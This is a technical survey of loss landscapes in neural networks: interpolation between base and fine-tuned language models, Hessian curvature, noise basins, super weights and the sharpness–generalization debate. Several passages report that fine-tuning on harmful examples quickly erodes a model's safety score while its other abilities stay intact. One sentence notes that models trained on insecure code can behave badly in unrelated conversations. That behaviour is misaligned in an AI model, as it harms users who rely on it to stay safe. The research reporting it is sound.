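For language models, the shape of the curve depends on the text used to measure the loss. A base model has learned only to continue text. Post-training teaches it to follow instructions or to reason at length, which improves its answers but often makes it slightly worse at predicting ordinary web pages.

Wang (2026), in *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training*, measured the loss on Wikipedia articles along the lines between four pairs of base and post-trained models (Qwen2.5-1.5B, Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B). The loss fell steadily from the post-trained end to the base end of each line, by 0.04 to 0.09 nats (the unit of cross-entropy with natural logarithms). The post-trained models' perplexity was therefore about 4% to 9% higher than the base models'.

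These curves rise all the way from the base model to the post-trained one, so they violate MLI. This only shows that the base models predict Wikipedia articles better. The loss between the two models never rose above both ends, which is a more useful test for lines between two working models.

*Thinking at the Right Size* shows how the loss along the line depends on the text used to measure it. On the Pile, a large collection of English text, the loss rises toward the post-trained end. On example answers written with or without explicit reasoning, a different end can have the lower loss, because each model does best on the kind of text it was trained to produce. The loss curves are smooth on all of these texts, as are those for accuracy on generated answers.

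In the same study, the lines between base and post-trained models stayed smooth even after the researchers shrank both models. They removed about every other layer from models with 4 billion weights, then trained the smaller models to imitate the originals, a process called distillation.

Distillation added similar but not identical changes to the two ends. Identical changes would have left the difference between the ends unchanged, so the lack of a barrier would have been unsurprising. For the Qwen3-4B base model and its Instruct version, the cosine between the changes was 0.73. Two changes of equal length with that cosine differ by a vector about 73% as long as either, so the ends moved considerably relative to each other without producing a barrier.

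### Large rises for the Coder and Math models

Wang found a very different result for Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which were both made from the Qwen2.5-1.5B base model by continued pretraining, or further training on large amounts of text. Wang moved the weights of either one transformer block (an attention sub-layer and a feed-forward sub-layer) or all the blocks toward their base values. The table gives the largest rise in loss above that of the fine-tuned model, in nats.

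| Fine-tuned model | Worst single block | All blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, post-trained | 0.0000 | 0.00 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, post-trained | 0.0004 | 0.00 |
| Mistral-7B, post-trained | 0.0016 | 0.00 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, post-trained | 0.0062 | 0.00 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, post-trained | 2.76 | 2.68 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 9.09 | 6.73 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 6.52 | 7.75 |

A rise of 6.73 nats multiplies perplexity by more than 800. Moving a single block back raised the loss by more than 0.1 nats for 27 of the 28 blocks in the Coder model and for 10 blocks in the Math model. In Llama-3.2-1B, almost all of the increase in loss came from the last block, with a small contribution from the first.

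These large numbers probably don't measure barriers between two complete models. Wang describes moving all the blocks, but a language model also has embeddings, which convert each word or word fragment into a list of numbers, and a final layer, which converts the blocks' output into word probabilities. If those parts kept their fine-tuned values, the far end of the line was a hybrid of the two models, not the base model.

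The losses support this interpretation. For Llama-3.2-1B, the loss rose from 3.22 nats at the post-trained end to 5.91 at the supposed base end. That is a perplexity of about 370, far too high for a working language model on Wikipedia text. The Qwen2.5-1.5B base blocks did slightly better than the post-trained ones in the first comparison but gave a very high loss in the comparisons with Coder and Math. The most likely cause is a mismatch between the base blocks and the other models' embeddings or final layers.

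The results still show that continued pretraining changed these models so much that their parts are no longer compatible with the base model's. It is still unknown whether a barrier separates the complete Coder model from its base. Wang's paper is also inconsistent about the experiment, because its results section reports measurements of loss along such lines but its discussion leaves them to future work.

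### Distance, shared pretraining and the kind of update

The simplest explanation for the smooth line is that fine-tuning moves the weights only a short distance. As in very wide networks, small weight changes keep the outputs almost linear in the weights, so the loss curve is convex and can't rise above the higher of its two ends. This holds for any text used to measure the loss, which would explain why changing the text tilts the curve without creating a barrier.

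The distances in Wang's models fit this explanation. Post-training moved the blocks by an average of 0.6% of the size of their weights in Mistral-7B, 1.5% in Qwen2.5-7B and 4.5% in Llama-3.1-8B, and none of these models' lines had a rise. The average was 15.6% in Llama-3.2-1B, whose line did have a rise. The 7-billion-weight Coder model had moved 83%.

But the models that moved farthest were also trained differently, so this comparison can't separate the effect of distance from that of the kind of update. Distance alone also doesn't predict a barrier in general, since Kwok and colleagues' fine-tuned ResNet-50s ended far apart with no barrier between them.

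Shared pretraining helps because it keeps the units of the two models in the same order. Wang randomly reordered the 8,960 hidden units in the feed-forward part of one Qwen2.5-1.5B block, along with their connections. The block still computed the same function to within rounding error, but the cosine between its weights and those of the post-trained block fell from about 1.000 to 0.002. Ordinary post-training leaves each unit matched to the same unit in the pretrained model.

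The Coder and Math results show that a common ancestor doesn't guarantee that models' parts stay interchangeable. *AlphaWiSE* (2026) reports a high-loss ridge between two versions of a model that learned in stages from several kinds of data, including text and images. A fixed mixture had a loss of 3.66 nats, and choosing the best single α lowered it only to 3.49. Using six values of α, one for each type of weight matrix or vector, lowered it to 3.11, which was still on the ridge. A retrieval score rose by 0.006 with a single learned α and by 0.076 with a separate α for every matrix or vector. A good mixture may therefore exist off the straight line even when the mixtures on it perform poorly.

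The kind of update also affects how much a model forgets. In *OPDArena*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained five Qwen base models, with 1.5 to 8 billion weights, on the same mathematics problems. The methods included supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce written solutions, and reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. The table gives the results for Qwen3-8B. The last two columns show how far the predictions moved from the base model's, measured by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical predictions and at most 0.69.

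| Qwen3-8B | Accuracy, mathematics | Accuracy, other tasks | Change in predictions, mathematics | Change in predictions, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 31.3% | 51.4% | – | – |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 47.3% | 48.5% | 0.069 | 0.030 |
| Reinforcement learning | 45.4% | 52.1% | 0.035 | 0.002 |

Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning improved performance on mathematics by similar amounts, but supervised fine-tuning changed predictions on other tasks about 13 times as much. Moving along the reinforcement-learning update therefore has little effect on those tasks, and accuracy stayed close to the base model's even when the update was scaled by more than 1. Forgetting grew faster along the supervised updates.

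For a small update g, Xu and colleagues derive that the change in predictions on a set of tasks d is approximately

D_d(α) ≈ (α²/8) gᵀF_d g,

where F_d is the Fisher information for those tasks. Halving α cuts the change to a quarter on every set of tasks. The ratio between the changes on two sets doesn't depend on α at all, only on the direction of the update. A weaker dose of a badly aimed update is still badly aimed, though it does less harm.

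### Why a mixture can beat both ends

In 2022, Wortsman and colleagues popularized mixing pretrained and fine-tuned weights with WiSE-FT (weight-space ensembling for fine-tuning). They wanted a fine-tuned image model to stay accurate on images unlike those in its fine-tuning data. *Rethinking Full-Weight LoRA with Domain and Task Adapter Scaling for Question Answering* (2026) applies the same principle to a language model that answers questions about Portuguese well-drilling reports, testing its fine-tuning updates at ten strengths from 0.1 to 1.0. Testing each strength requires a new evaluation but no further training.

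Weights between the pretrained and fine-tuned models can have a lower average loss over an old task and a new one than either model. Suppose both losses are quadratic along the line, with the old task's loss lowest at the pretrained weights and the new task's loss lowest at the fine-tuned weights. A fraction α of the way to the fine-tuned weights, the model has 1 − (1−α)² of the full improvement on the new task and α² of the full damage on the old one. At α = 0.6, that is 84% of the improvement and 36% of the damage. If the full improvement and the full damage are equally large, the average loss is the same at both ends and lowest halfway between them.

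Xu and colleagues saw this kind of trade-off in their supervised models. They tested nine strengths from 0 to 2 and found that moving back toward the base model could keep much of the gain in mathematics while restoring accuracy on other tasks. For some runs, an intermediate strength was better than the fine-tuned endpoint on both mathematics and the other tasks.

For reinforcement learning, the strengths that beat the endpoint on both counts were above 1. One reading is that supervised fine-tuning had gone too far along its direction and reinforcement learning had stopped too early. Xu and colleagues note that the learning rate and the amount of training can shift these points, so they aren't fixed properties of the two methods. Increasing the strength further above 1 often lowered accuracy in mathematics as well.

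A model can behave like the fine-tuned one without lying near this line. Xu and colleagues trained new copies of the base models to imitate the reinforcement-learning models on text that the copies generated. The Qwen3-4B copy's predictions became very similar to its teacher's, but its weights moved well away from the line between the base model and the teacher and remained far from the teacher's weights.

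### Gradual and abrupt changes

Yang, Si and colleagues (2026), in *System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation*, interpolated between models that answer directly and models that first write out their reasoning. One pair was the Instruct and Thinking versions of Qwen3-4B, both post-trained. The other was Qwen2.5-Math-7B and DeepSeek's fine-tuned version of it, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks and the share of answers containing the marker that the reasoning models write before their reasoning. In both pairs, α = 1 is the reasoning model.

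| α | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B pair, accuracy | 78.4% | 81.0% | 85.3% | 89.9% | 88.2% |
| Qwen3-4B pair, answers with marker | 0% | 0% | 64% | 100% | 100% |
| 7B pair, accuracy | 34.6% | 52.0% | 57.6% | 66.2% | 67.3% |
| 7B pair, answers with marker | 0% | 0% | 18% | 79% | 100% |

As the weights move back from the reasoning model, accuracy changes fairly gradually in both pairs, but the marker goes from appearing in nearly every answer at α = 0.7 to appearing in none at 0.3. In the 7B pair, more than half of the accuracy gain remains at 0.3, so someone who checked only for the marker would wrongly conclude that the fine-tuning had been undone.

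The marker also disappears at different values of α for different kinds of questions. In the 7B pair at α = 0.5, it appeared in 71% of answers to grade-school problems, 13% of answers to harder problems from the MATH-500 benchmark, and no answers to problems from the AIME, a difficult American math competition.

A model's behavior can change abruptly even when its internals change smoothly. Yang and colleagues found that the internal signals at the marker closely tracked α, with a correlation of 0.974 between α and the signals' main direction of variation. Suppose the log-odds of writing the marker rise evenly from −20 at α = 0 to 20 at α = 1. The probability of the marker is then 1.8% at α = 0.4, 50% at 0.5 and 98.2% at 0.6, so the behavior changes almost completely over a fifth of the line. Accuracy curves are usually smoother because they average over many problems whose answers change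 at different values of α.

The Qwen3-4B mixture at α = 0.7 was more accurate than either original model, and its answers were shorter than the Thinking model's. On the 2025 AIME, it scored 75.0% with an average of 16,086 tokens (words or word fragments), while the Thinking model scored 71.7% with 21,340. In the 7B pair, no mixture had a higher average accuracy than the reasoning model. Choosing α separately for each question worked better than using a fixed α, giving 91.6% accuracy for the Qwen3-4B pair with 29% fewer tokens than the Thinking model.

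Yang and colleagues attribute the predictable behavior to the two Qwen models lying in one basin. Their evidence is that corresponding layers have a cosine similarity above 0.99, but they did not measure the loss between the models. High similarity makes a smooth line likely but does not prove it. The blocks of Llama-3.2-1B and its base also have a cosine similarity of at least 0.99, yet Wang found that the last block could not be moved back safely.

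In *Revisiting Model Interpolation for Efficient Reasoning*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) likewise describe three stages between Instruct and Thinking models, each with its own pattern of reasoning. These stages are more consistent with abrupt changes than with a steady shift from one model's behavior to the other's.

Other behaviors change more gradually. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) interpolated between the weights of coding models and found a trade-off between producing correct programs and producing efficient ones. The trade-off continued along the line past the trained models. The usable range of the strength α was narrower for a model with 7 billion weights than for one with 32 billion. When α fell below −1, most of the smaller model's failures were formatting errors.

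Two studies scale the effect of fine-tuning inside the running model instead of scaling the weights. *TuCo* (2025) varies this effect between 0.75 and 1.25 times its normal strength. In most of the models it tested, agreement with statements of Christian belief rose gradually with strength. The range is too narrow to show whether this agreement would disappear suddenly at lower strengths.

*LARA* (2026) reports results over a wider range of strengths for small trained modules added to a frozen language model. Perplexity moved steadily from the base value at strength 0 to the trained value at strength 1, whether the modules were in six layers or one. At strength 3, the six-layer version's perplexity rose from 1.71 to 219, so the steady change between the two models did not predict perplexity beyond the trained one.

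## Why do most small changes do little harm while a few ruin the network?

The loss of a trained network curves steeply in only a small share of directions, and a random change to the weights lies almost entirely along the others. A change along a steep direction can therefore do as much damage as a random change hundreds or thousands of times as long. Similarly, many language models still answer questions correctly after noise has altered every weight, but some can't write coherent text after one particular weight is set to zero.

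### Average and worst-case damage

At a minimum the gradient is zero, so a small change δ raises the loss by about ½δᵀHδ. Suppose δ is a random change with variance σ² for each weight. Multiplying out δᵀHδ gives one term for every pair of weights. The terms that pair two different weights average zero because the draws are independent, and each weight's own term averages σ² times its entry on the Hessian's diagonal. The sum of that diagonal is the trace, tr(H), which also equals the sum of all the eigenvalues. The average rise in loss is therefore

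½σ² tr(H).

A worst-case change of length ρ points along the steepest eigenvector. With λ_max as the largest eigenvalue, it raises the loss by

½ρ² λ_max.

In a hypothetical network with a billion weights, suppose the Hessian has a trace of 100,000 and a largest eigenvalue of 100. A random change of length 1 has σ² = 10⁻⁹ and raises the loss by 0.00005 on average, while a worst-case change of the same length raises it by 50. The worst-case increase is a million times larger because the largest eigenvalue is a million times the average one. The increase grows with the square of the length, so a random change has to be 1,000 times as long as a worst-case one to raise the loss by the same amount.

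The expansion would fail long before the loss rose by 50, because a language model that guesses evenly among 50,000 tokens has a loss of only 10.8. A more realistic comparison is a rise of 0.5, which takes a worst-case change of length 0.1 or a random change of length 100.

Different random changes also do nearly the same amount of damage. If no eigenvalue is negative, the standard deviation of the rise in loss is at most √(2λ_max/tr(H)) times its average, which is 4.5% here. Testing a few random directions is therefore enough to estimate the damage along almost all of them, but it gives no information about the worst one.

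Most directions of practical interest are neither random nor the worst. The curvature along any direction of length 1 is

Σᵢ cᵢ²λᵢ,

where cᵢ is the direction's component along eigenvector i. Kalra and colleagues use this average to relate the curvature along a training step to the largest eigenvalue. A random direction gives every eigenvalue about the same weight, 1/d. If just 1% of a direction's squared length lies along an eigenvector with curvature 100, the curvature is at least 1 when the other eigenvalues aren't negative. That is 10,000 times the average in the invented network.

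Real training usually stops before the gradient reaches zero. The remaining slope doesn't change the average damage from random noise, because the noise is as likely to move the weights downhill as uphill. But it increases the worst-case damage from a change of size ρ by up to ρ times the length of the gradient.

### Measured curvature

A gap this large between random and worst-case damage requires a few eigenvalues to be far larger than the rest, and researchers have found this pattern in many networks. As Meterez, Nair and colleagues recount in *A Defense of the Quadratic Model* (2026), Sagun and colleagues calculated the eigenvalues of small networks exactly in 2016 and 2017. Papyan, Ghorbani and others then estimated those of larger image classifiers. They found a large bulk of eigenvalues and a few outliers, roughly one per class. *On the Power-Law Hessian Spectrums in Deep Learning*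 (2022) reports that the eigenvalues of trained networks roughly follow a power law, with each eigenvalue proportional to its rank raised to a negative power.

For larger networks, researchers use the Lanczos method. It repeatedly multiplies a random direction by the Hessian and builds a small matrix whose eigenvalues represent groups of the Hessian's eigenvalues. Meterez and colleagues used 1,200 multiplications on language models with 168 million weights, which let them resolve eigenvalues down to about a millionth of the largest. This took about 750 GB of memory for each checkpoint.

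In models trained with small and medium batches, roughly the first 8,192 eigenvalues were distinctly larger than the rest, matching the 8,192 tokens in the models' vocabulary. Their eigenvectors lay mostly in the final layer, which gives each token a score. Image classifiers similarly have one outlier per class, and a language model treats every token as a possible class. These steep directions make up about 0.005% of all directions.

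The remaining eigenvectors were spread across all types of layer in proportion to the number of weights in each. To study this tail, Meterez and colleagues measured the Gauss–Newton matrix, the part of the Hessian that would remain if the network's outputs were linear in its weights. In its tail, the eigenvalues shrink by a factor of about nine for every tenfold increase in rank. Each tenfold range of ranks has ten times as many eigenvalues as the one before, each about a ninth as large, so it contributes a similar amount to the trace. The damage from random noise therefore comes partly from millions of tiny curvatures, and removing the few steepest directions wouldn't eliminate it.

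The full Hessians also had negative eigenvalues, so these models were not at a minimum. Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, found very large negative eigenvalues in OpenAI's open-weight model with 120 billion weights. That measurement is only indicative, because it used ten Lanczos steps and short passages from Wikipedia, and the researchers don't know what text the model was trained on.

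Spectra of this kind are also easy to get wrong, and one that shows no steep directions may be the result of numerical error. Granziol and Juarev estimate each multiplication by the Hessian from the gradients at two nearby weight settings. For a Pythia model with 160 million weights, isolated outliers appeared when the step to each setting had a length between 0.0001 and 0.001. With a step of 0.00001 or 0.01, the spectrum resembled that of a random matrix, with no clear outliers.

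Curvature can't be measured one layer at a time either. When Granziol and Juarev ignored the parts of the Hessian that link different layers of a Qwen model with 0.6 billion weights, the average relative error was 94%. This agrees with the reset experiments, where the damage from changing several layers together often differed greatly from the sum of the separate damages.

### Where the approximation breaks down

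The trace formula predicts that doubling the noise quadruples the damage. We can test this with numbers from *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025). Chen, Wei and colleagues trained a GPT-2 model with 127 million weights and measured its loss on web text after adding Gaussian noise to its weights. The last row below shows the rise in loss that the formula predicts, calculated from the measured rise at σ = 0.01.

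| σ | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.015 | 0.020 | 0.025 | 0.030 | 0.035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured rise in loss | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.63 | 1.57 | 3.03 | 4.36 |
| Predicted rise | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.98 |

The fit implies a trace of about 1,600, or an average eigenvalue of roughly 0.00001. The formula works up to a σ of about 0.01, but it predicts only half the actual damage at 0.02 and less than a quarter of it at 0.035. So beyond a certain distance, the damage grows much faster than the curvature at the trained weights suggests.

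Meterez and colleagues tested a quadratic approximation along the directions that matter for training. At ten points in a run, they replaced the true loss with a quadratic that used the Gauss–Newton matrix and trained on it for up to another 10% of the run. They counted the prediction as good while it was within 10% of the true fall in loss. It stayed good for less than 2% of the run from checkpoints in the first half of training, and for 8.4% to 10%, depending on the batch size, from the checkpoint at 90%. The learning rate was falling by then, so the weights probably moved less, which would keep any local approximation accurate for longer.

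### Basins in language models

Chen and colleagues studied how noise affects the abilities of much larger models. They took instruction-following versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and a Mistral model with 8 billion weights, and moved each model's weights along a random Gaussian direction. They then scored the models on four benchmarks: MMLU for general knowledge, GSM8K for grade-school mathematics, HumanEval for programming, and AdvBench for safe responses to harmful requests.

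The scores stayed nearly constant up to a certain amount of noise and then collapsed. Chen and colleagues call the stable region a basin. For Qwen2.5-7B, the general score stayed at 76% and the mathematics score at 84% until σ reached 0.0015, and the safety score stayed at 100% until 0.001. The programming score was less stable, falling from 88% without noise to 80% at a σ of 0.003, 45% at 0.005 and zero at 0.006. In a model of this size, a σ of 0.001 corresponds to a total change of length 84.

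Chen and colleagues compared six Qwen2.5 models and found that larger models had wider basins. The smallest, with 0.5 billion weights, had a smooth curve with no clear flat region. The basin of the 32-billion-weight model was nearly twice as wide in σ as that of the 7-billion-weight model. Since the same σ produces a longer change when there are more weights, the larger model's weights could move about four times as far in total within its basin.

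This growth may occur because the trace is smaller in larger models, even though it is the sum of more eigenvalues. It could also occur because larger models choose the right answers by a wider margin, so a similar rise in loss changes fewer answers. The study doesn't distinguish between these explanations, and it compares models from only one family.

Chen and colleagues also argue that pretraining creates a wide basin for basic abilities, and that later training creates narrower ones for safety, mathematics and programming. This is less certain, because they didn't test any of these models before instruction training. The safety basin was much narrower than the basic one in Mistral, but just as wide in Llama and Qwen.

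### Testing directions at random

Nobody can test every direction in a space of 7 billion dimensions, but a random sample can show how common harmless directions are. If 44 random directions all turn out harmless, that is strong evidence that more than 90% of all directions are harmless, because otherwise the chance of this result would be below 1%, regardless of the number of dimensions.

Chen and colleagues applied a standard method of this kind, the Clopper–Pearson bound, to Qwen2.5-7B's safety score. They concluded with 99% confidence that more than 90% of directions leave the score exactly unchanged at a σ of 0.01, and more than 65% at 0.02. These noise levels are hard to reconcile with their other results, in which the safety score was constant only up to 0.001 and the programming score was already zero at 0.006. They also give the σ of the same model's safety basin as 0.003. There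 is good evidence that a stable region exists, but its exact size remains uncertain.

A random sample also can't rule out rare harmful directions, so Chen and colleagues used an optimizer to search for the change of a given length that lowered the score most. In all three models and on every benchmark, the score had already fallen to its worst value at the smallest length they plotted. This is compatible with most random changes doing little harm. In a network with a billion weights, a trace of 100,000 gives an average eigenvalue of 0.0001, but the largest eigenvalue can still be 100.

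### Scores and likelihoods

The basin has a flat floor only when the score counts answers as right or wrong. When Chen and colleagues used a benchmark based on likelihood, the probability that the model assigns to a given text, performance changed smoothly. They say this is why Peng and colleagues had earlier found a gradual decline instead of basins.

One model can produce both curves. Suppose it chooses between two answers, and the right one's score is higher by 4. The loss is 0.018. If noise cuts the lead to 1, the loss rises to 0.31, about 17 times as much, but the model still gives the right answer. A benchmark score can therefore stay flat while the loss rises, provided that the model has a large lead on most questions.

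Chen and colleagues reply that the basins are more than a threshold effect. Inside a basin, noise often changes the wording of a model's response while its final answer stays correct, even when the model always picks its most likely next token. They call this "semantic stability" and suggest that the basin contains many functions whose outputs have equivalent meaning.

This answers only the narrowest version of the objection, in which the text stays the same because the most likely token stays the same at every step. But a benchmark that accepts many wordings also has a threshold, because its score drops only when a right answer becomes wrong. The published examples are limited to refusals of one harmful request, most with nearly identical openings. They show that some changes in wording are harmless, but not that the loss is flat. The right-or-wrong score may be the more useful measure of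 whether a compressed or slightly altered model will still work, but the smooth loss is a better guide for an explanation in terms of curvature.

### Fine-tuning directions

Fine-tuning changes the weights in a direction that depends on the data, so its effect on earlier abilities should lie between that of a random direction and that of the worst one. Chen and colleagues compared three fine-tuning directions in Qwen2.5-7B. Moving toward an official version with a longer context harmed the safety score about as little as moving in a random direction. The basin was narrower in the direction produced by training on a general instruction dataset, which differed more from the original data. In a direction produced by training on harmful examples, safety fell quickly while the scores for general knowledge, mathematics and programming stayed intact.

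Damage can be selective in other cases too. Chen and colleagues computed one direction from code with hidden security flaws and another from correct versions of the same code. The basin for general knowledge was similarly wide along both, but the safety basin was much narrower along the flawed-code direction. This fits an earlier finding that models trained on such code can behave badly in unrelated conversations while remaining capable.

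Distance alone is therefore a poor guide to whether fine-tuning is safe. Chen and colleagues estimate that the basin of Qwen2.5-7B extends about 251 from the original weights in random directions. The official long-context version was 152 away from the original and the model trained on general instructions was only 3.1 away, yet the basin was narrower in the direction of the instruction-trained model. One run on harmful examples moved the weights just 0.07.

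The GPT-2 experiments show the effect of direction more clearly. Fine-tuning on another collection of web text moved the weights by about 0.56 and raised the loss on the original text by 0.46. Random noise a hundred times as long raised it by only 0.02. This contradicts the study's claim that random noise gives an upper limit on the harm from benign fine-tuning, at least for changes of equal length. Training on useful data can do harm without being designed to, because it follows gradients, which can have large components along steep directions.

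Some evidence supports a weaker version of the claim, that models that tolerate more noise may forget less. Chen and colleagues trained another GPT-2 with Gaussian noise in its weights at every step, so that the optimizer lowered the average loss of the noisy network. With noise of σ = 0.035 in the weights, this model's loss was 3.52, compared with 7.41 for the ordinarily trained model. At the largest fine-tuning distance in the web-text test, its loss on the original text was 6.69, compared with 8.53 for the ordinarily trained model.

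However, models that tolerate noise better don't always forget less. A version of GPT-2 trained with light dropout, which multiplied its internal signals by random factors, also tolerated noise better than the ordinary model, with a loss of 4.97. But it forgot more, with a loss of 10.42 after the same amount of fine-tuning.

Chen and colleagues also derive a guarantee that holds for every direction, including the worst. It applies to a network with fresh Gaussian noise added to its weights. If the average score of this noisy network is p, then after any change of length D the score is at least

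Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − D/σ),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard Gaussian draw falls below x. With p = 0.9 and σ = 0.003, the guaranteed score drops to 50% at a distance of only 0.0038. The noise itself has a length of about 251, because it touches 7 billion weights at once, but a worst-case change can concentrate on a single direction. Ordinary fine-tuning moves the weights far beyond the guaranteed distance, as the researchers acknowledge, so the guarantee has little practical use at present.

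Leaving a basin sometimes helps. Kalra and colleagues measured the curvature of the pretraining loss along fine-tuning updates of OLMo-2. Adding more pretraining data to the fine-tuning mixture lowered that curvature and helped keep the model in its original basin. The model scored better on general knowledge when it stayed in that basin, but better on mathematics when it left.

### Single weights that disable a model

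Some language models have a harmful direction that changes only one weight. *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that setting a single weight to zero can raise perplexity a thousandfold and reduce accuracy to the level of guessing. The paper calls such weights "super weights".

For example, Apple researchers report that removing Llama-7B's one super weight leaves the model unable to produce meaningful text. Removing thousands of other unusually large weights, including some larger than the super weight, does only slight damage.

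Super weights lie in the last matrix of a feed-forward sub-layer, usually early in the network. Each one produces an extremely large internal signal, which skip connections carry through the later layers at nearly constant strength, whatever the input. Without this signal, common words such as "the" become much more likely and words that carry meaning become less likely.

*Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag, 2026) repeated the removal test in five models, using the positions that Yu and colleagues published. ARC-Easy is a set of four-choice science questions, so guessing scores about 25%.

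| Model | Weights set to zero | Perplexity before | Perplexity after | ARC-Easy before | ARC-Easy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 2 | 13.09 | 47,951 | 60.6% | 27.0% |
| OLMo-7B | 2 | 9.59 | 42,024 | 73.3% | 60.5% |
| Phi-3-mini | 6 | 9.48 | 3,543 | 81.9% | 34.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 8.08 | Infinite | 80.3% | 25.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 3 | 7.44 | Infinite | 80.8% | 25.1% |

Subramanian and colleagues zeroed the two largest weights in the same type of matrix in five other models and saw no measurable change. They conclude that the effect isn't universal. The result shows that size alone doesn't identify a super weight, since the largest weights in one of the unaffected models were bigger than those in OLMo-1B. But it doesn't rule out super weights in these five models, because the researchers didn't look for the unusual internal signals that Yu and colleagues used to find them.

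A network can tolerate random noise and still depend on a few super weights. The largest weights in OLMo-1B are about 0.83 in size, so removing two weights moves the network a distance of at most 1.2. Random noise with a σ of 0.001 moves a model of that size by about 36, but it changes each weight by only around 0.001, which leaves a super weight almost intact. Setting a super weight to zero is a much larger change to that weight, so the second-order expansion may not describe its effect well.

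Training only the super weights is harmful too. Subramanian and colleagues trained between 100 and 8,192 of them in the OLMo models while keeping all other weights fixed, and accuracy on ARC-Easy fell to about 25%. When they trained 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the same matrices of OLMo-1B, accuracy rose from 60.65% to 64.18%. They attribute the collapse partly to much higher curvature at the super weights. The comparison with random weights used only one run.

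Mixture-of-experts models have similar weak points. Each layer of such a model contains many separate feed-forward parts, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (2025) finds super weights inside a few of these experts, and removing them makes the models produce repetitive, uninformative text. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (Qin et al., 2026) reports that disabling three to ten neurons can destroy a model's language ability. These neurons, too, lie almost entirely in the last matrix of the feed-forward sub-layers, mostly in the outer layers of the network.

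Weights also differ in importance outside these extreme cases. *Cherry on Top* (Cui and Wang, 2024) found in several model families that a small subset of weights strongly affects performance, while the vast majority have little effect. The paper uses this finding to compress models by storing the important weights at high precision and the rest at lower precision.

But protecting super weights isn't enough to make compression safe. *Rethinking the Role of Tensor Decompositions in Post-Training LLM Compression* (2026) examines compression that replaces each weight matrix with a simpler one of lower rank. Restoring the super weight was necessary to recover the layer's normal signals, but it didn't fully recover them. A layer without a super weight responded to this compression in much the same way. Compression error is systematic and larger in some directions than others, so a model that tolerates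 Gaussian noise may still fail when compression introduces an error of the same overall size.

### Rescaling the weights

Many different settings of a network's weights can compute the same function, and the curvature of the loss can differ between them. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) used this fact in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* to make an influential argument against flatness as a measure of how well a network will do on new data.

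Because a ReLU's output scales with its input, you can multiply one layer's weights by 10 and divide the next layer's by 10 without changing what a ReLU network computes. Take a network that computes v·ReLU(wx) and should output 1 when x = 1, with loss (1 − vw)². The weights w = 1, v = 1 and the weights w = 10, v = 0.1 give the same output for every input. At any minimum of this loss, one eigenvalue of the Hessian is zero and the other is

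2(v² + w²).

The larger eigenvalue is 4 for the first pair and about 200 for the second. The trace equals the larger eigenvalue here, so both standard measures of sharpness are about fifty times higher for the second pair, although the function is identical. Dinh and colleagues prove that the largest eigenvalue can be made arbitrarily large in this way at any minimum of such a network where the Hessian is nonzero.

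Another definition measures flatness by the volume of the connected region where the loss stays close to its minimum. But rescaling a small low-loss region by larger and larger factors produces an endless series of low-loss regions, all connected to one another. Their total volume is infinite, so this definition makes every minimum equally flat.

The objection concerns the link between flatness and performance on new data, so curvature can still help predict damage. In the example, adding 0.1 to v changes the output from 1 to 1.1 for the first pair of weights, which raises the loss to 0.01. For the second pair, the same change moves the output from 1 to 2 and raises the loss to 1. The second network is more fragile to noise of a fixed size, even though both would do equally well on new data.

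The learning rate also limits curvature during training, which rules out the sharpest rescaled versions. An optimizer therefore won't necessarily find a sharp copy of a good network, even though one exists.

### Sharpness and performance on new data

The idea that flat minima generalize well is much older than this dispute and goes back to Hochreiter and Schmidhuber in 1997. A network in a flat region works even if its weights are imprecise, so it takes less information to describe. They argued that this should make it less prone to overfitting.

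One reply to Dinh and colleagues is to use a measure that rescaling doesn't affect. Adaptive sharpness, for instance, perturbs each weight in proportion to its size. If w and v both grow by 5% in the example, the output becomes 1.1025 for either pair of weights. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) notes in its history of the debate that measures unaffected by rescaling have again linked flatness to good performance on new data.

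*Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) instead uses the Fisher information to measure distance by how much a weight change alters the output probabilities. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, its sharpness measure tracked test performance across optimizers, batch sizes and learning rates in ways that ordinary sharpness did not. But the experiments don't fully answer the objection about rescaling, because they use an estimate that rescaling affects, unlike the exact measure.

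*A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023), the broadest test, however, found that sharpness did not correlate well with performance on new data. It examined several kinds of adaptive sharpness in networks trained from scratch on ImageNet and CIFAR-10, and in fine-tuned image and language models. Sharpness correlated more closely with training settings such as the learning rate, which can help or hurt performance depending on the task. In several cases, sharper networks did better on data unlike their training data.

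Another problem with sharpness as a predictor, besides rescaling, is that training settings can affect both sharpness and accuracy. If a high learning rate makes networks flatter and more accurate in one experiment, flatness will appear to predict accuracy there. The relationship can reverse in another experiment where a high rate is harmful. Optimizers designed to find flat regions can improve performance on new data, which is stronger evidence than a correlation that flatness helps. But these optimizers may also change the network in other ways, so the improvement doesn't prove that flatness is the cause.

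*A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* proposes that sharpness should be judged against the complexity of the function the network has learned. A task with intricate boundaries between classes may need outputs that change more quickly, and therefore a sharper minimum, than a simple task does. On this view, sharpness that indicates overfitting on one task can be necessary for good performance on another.

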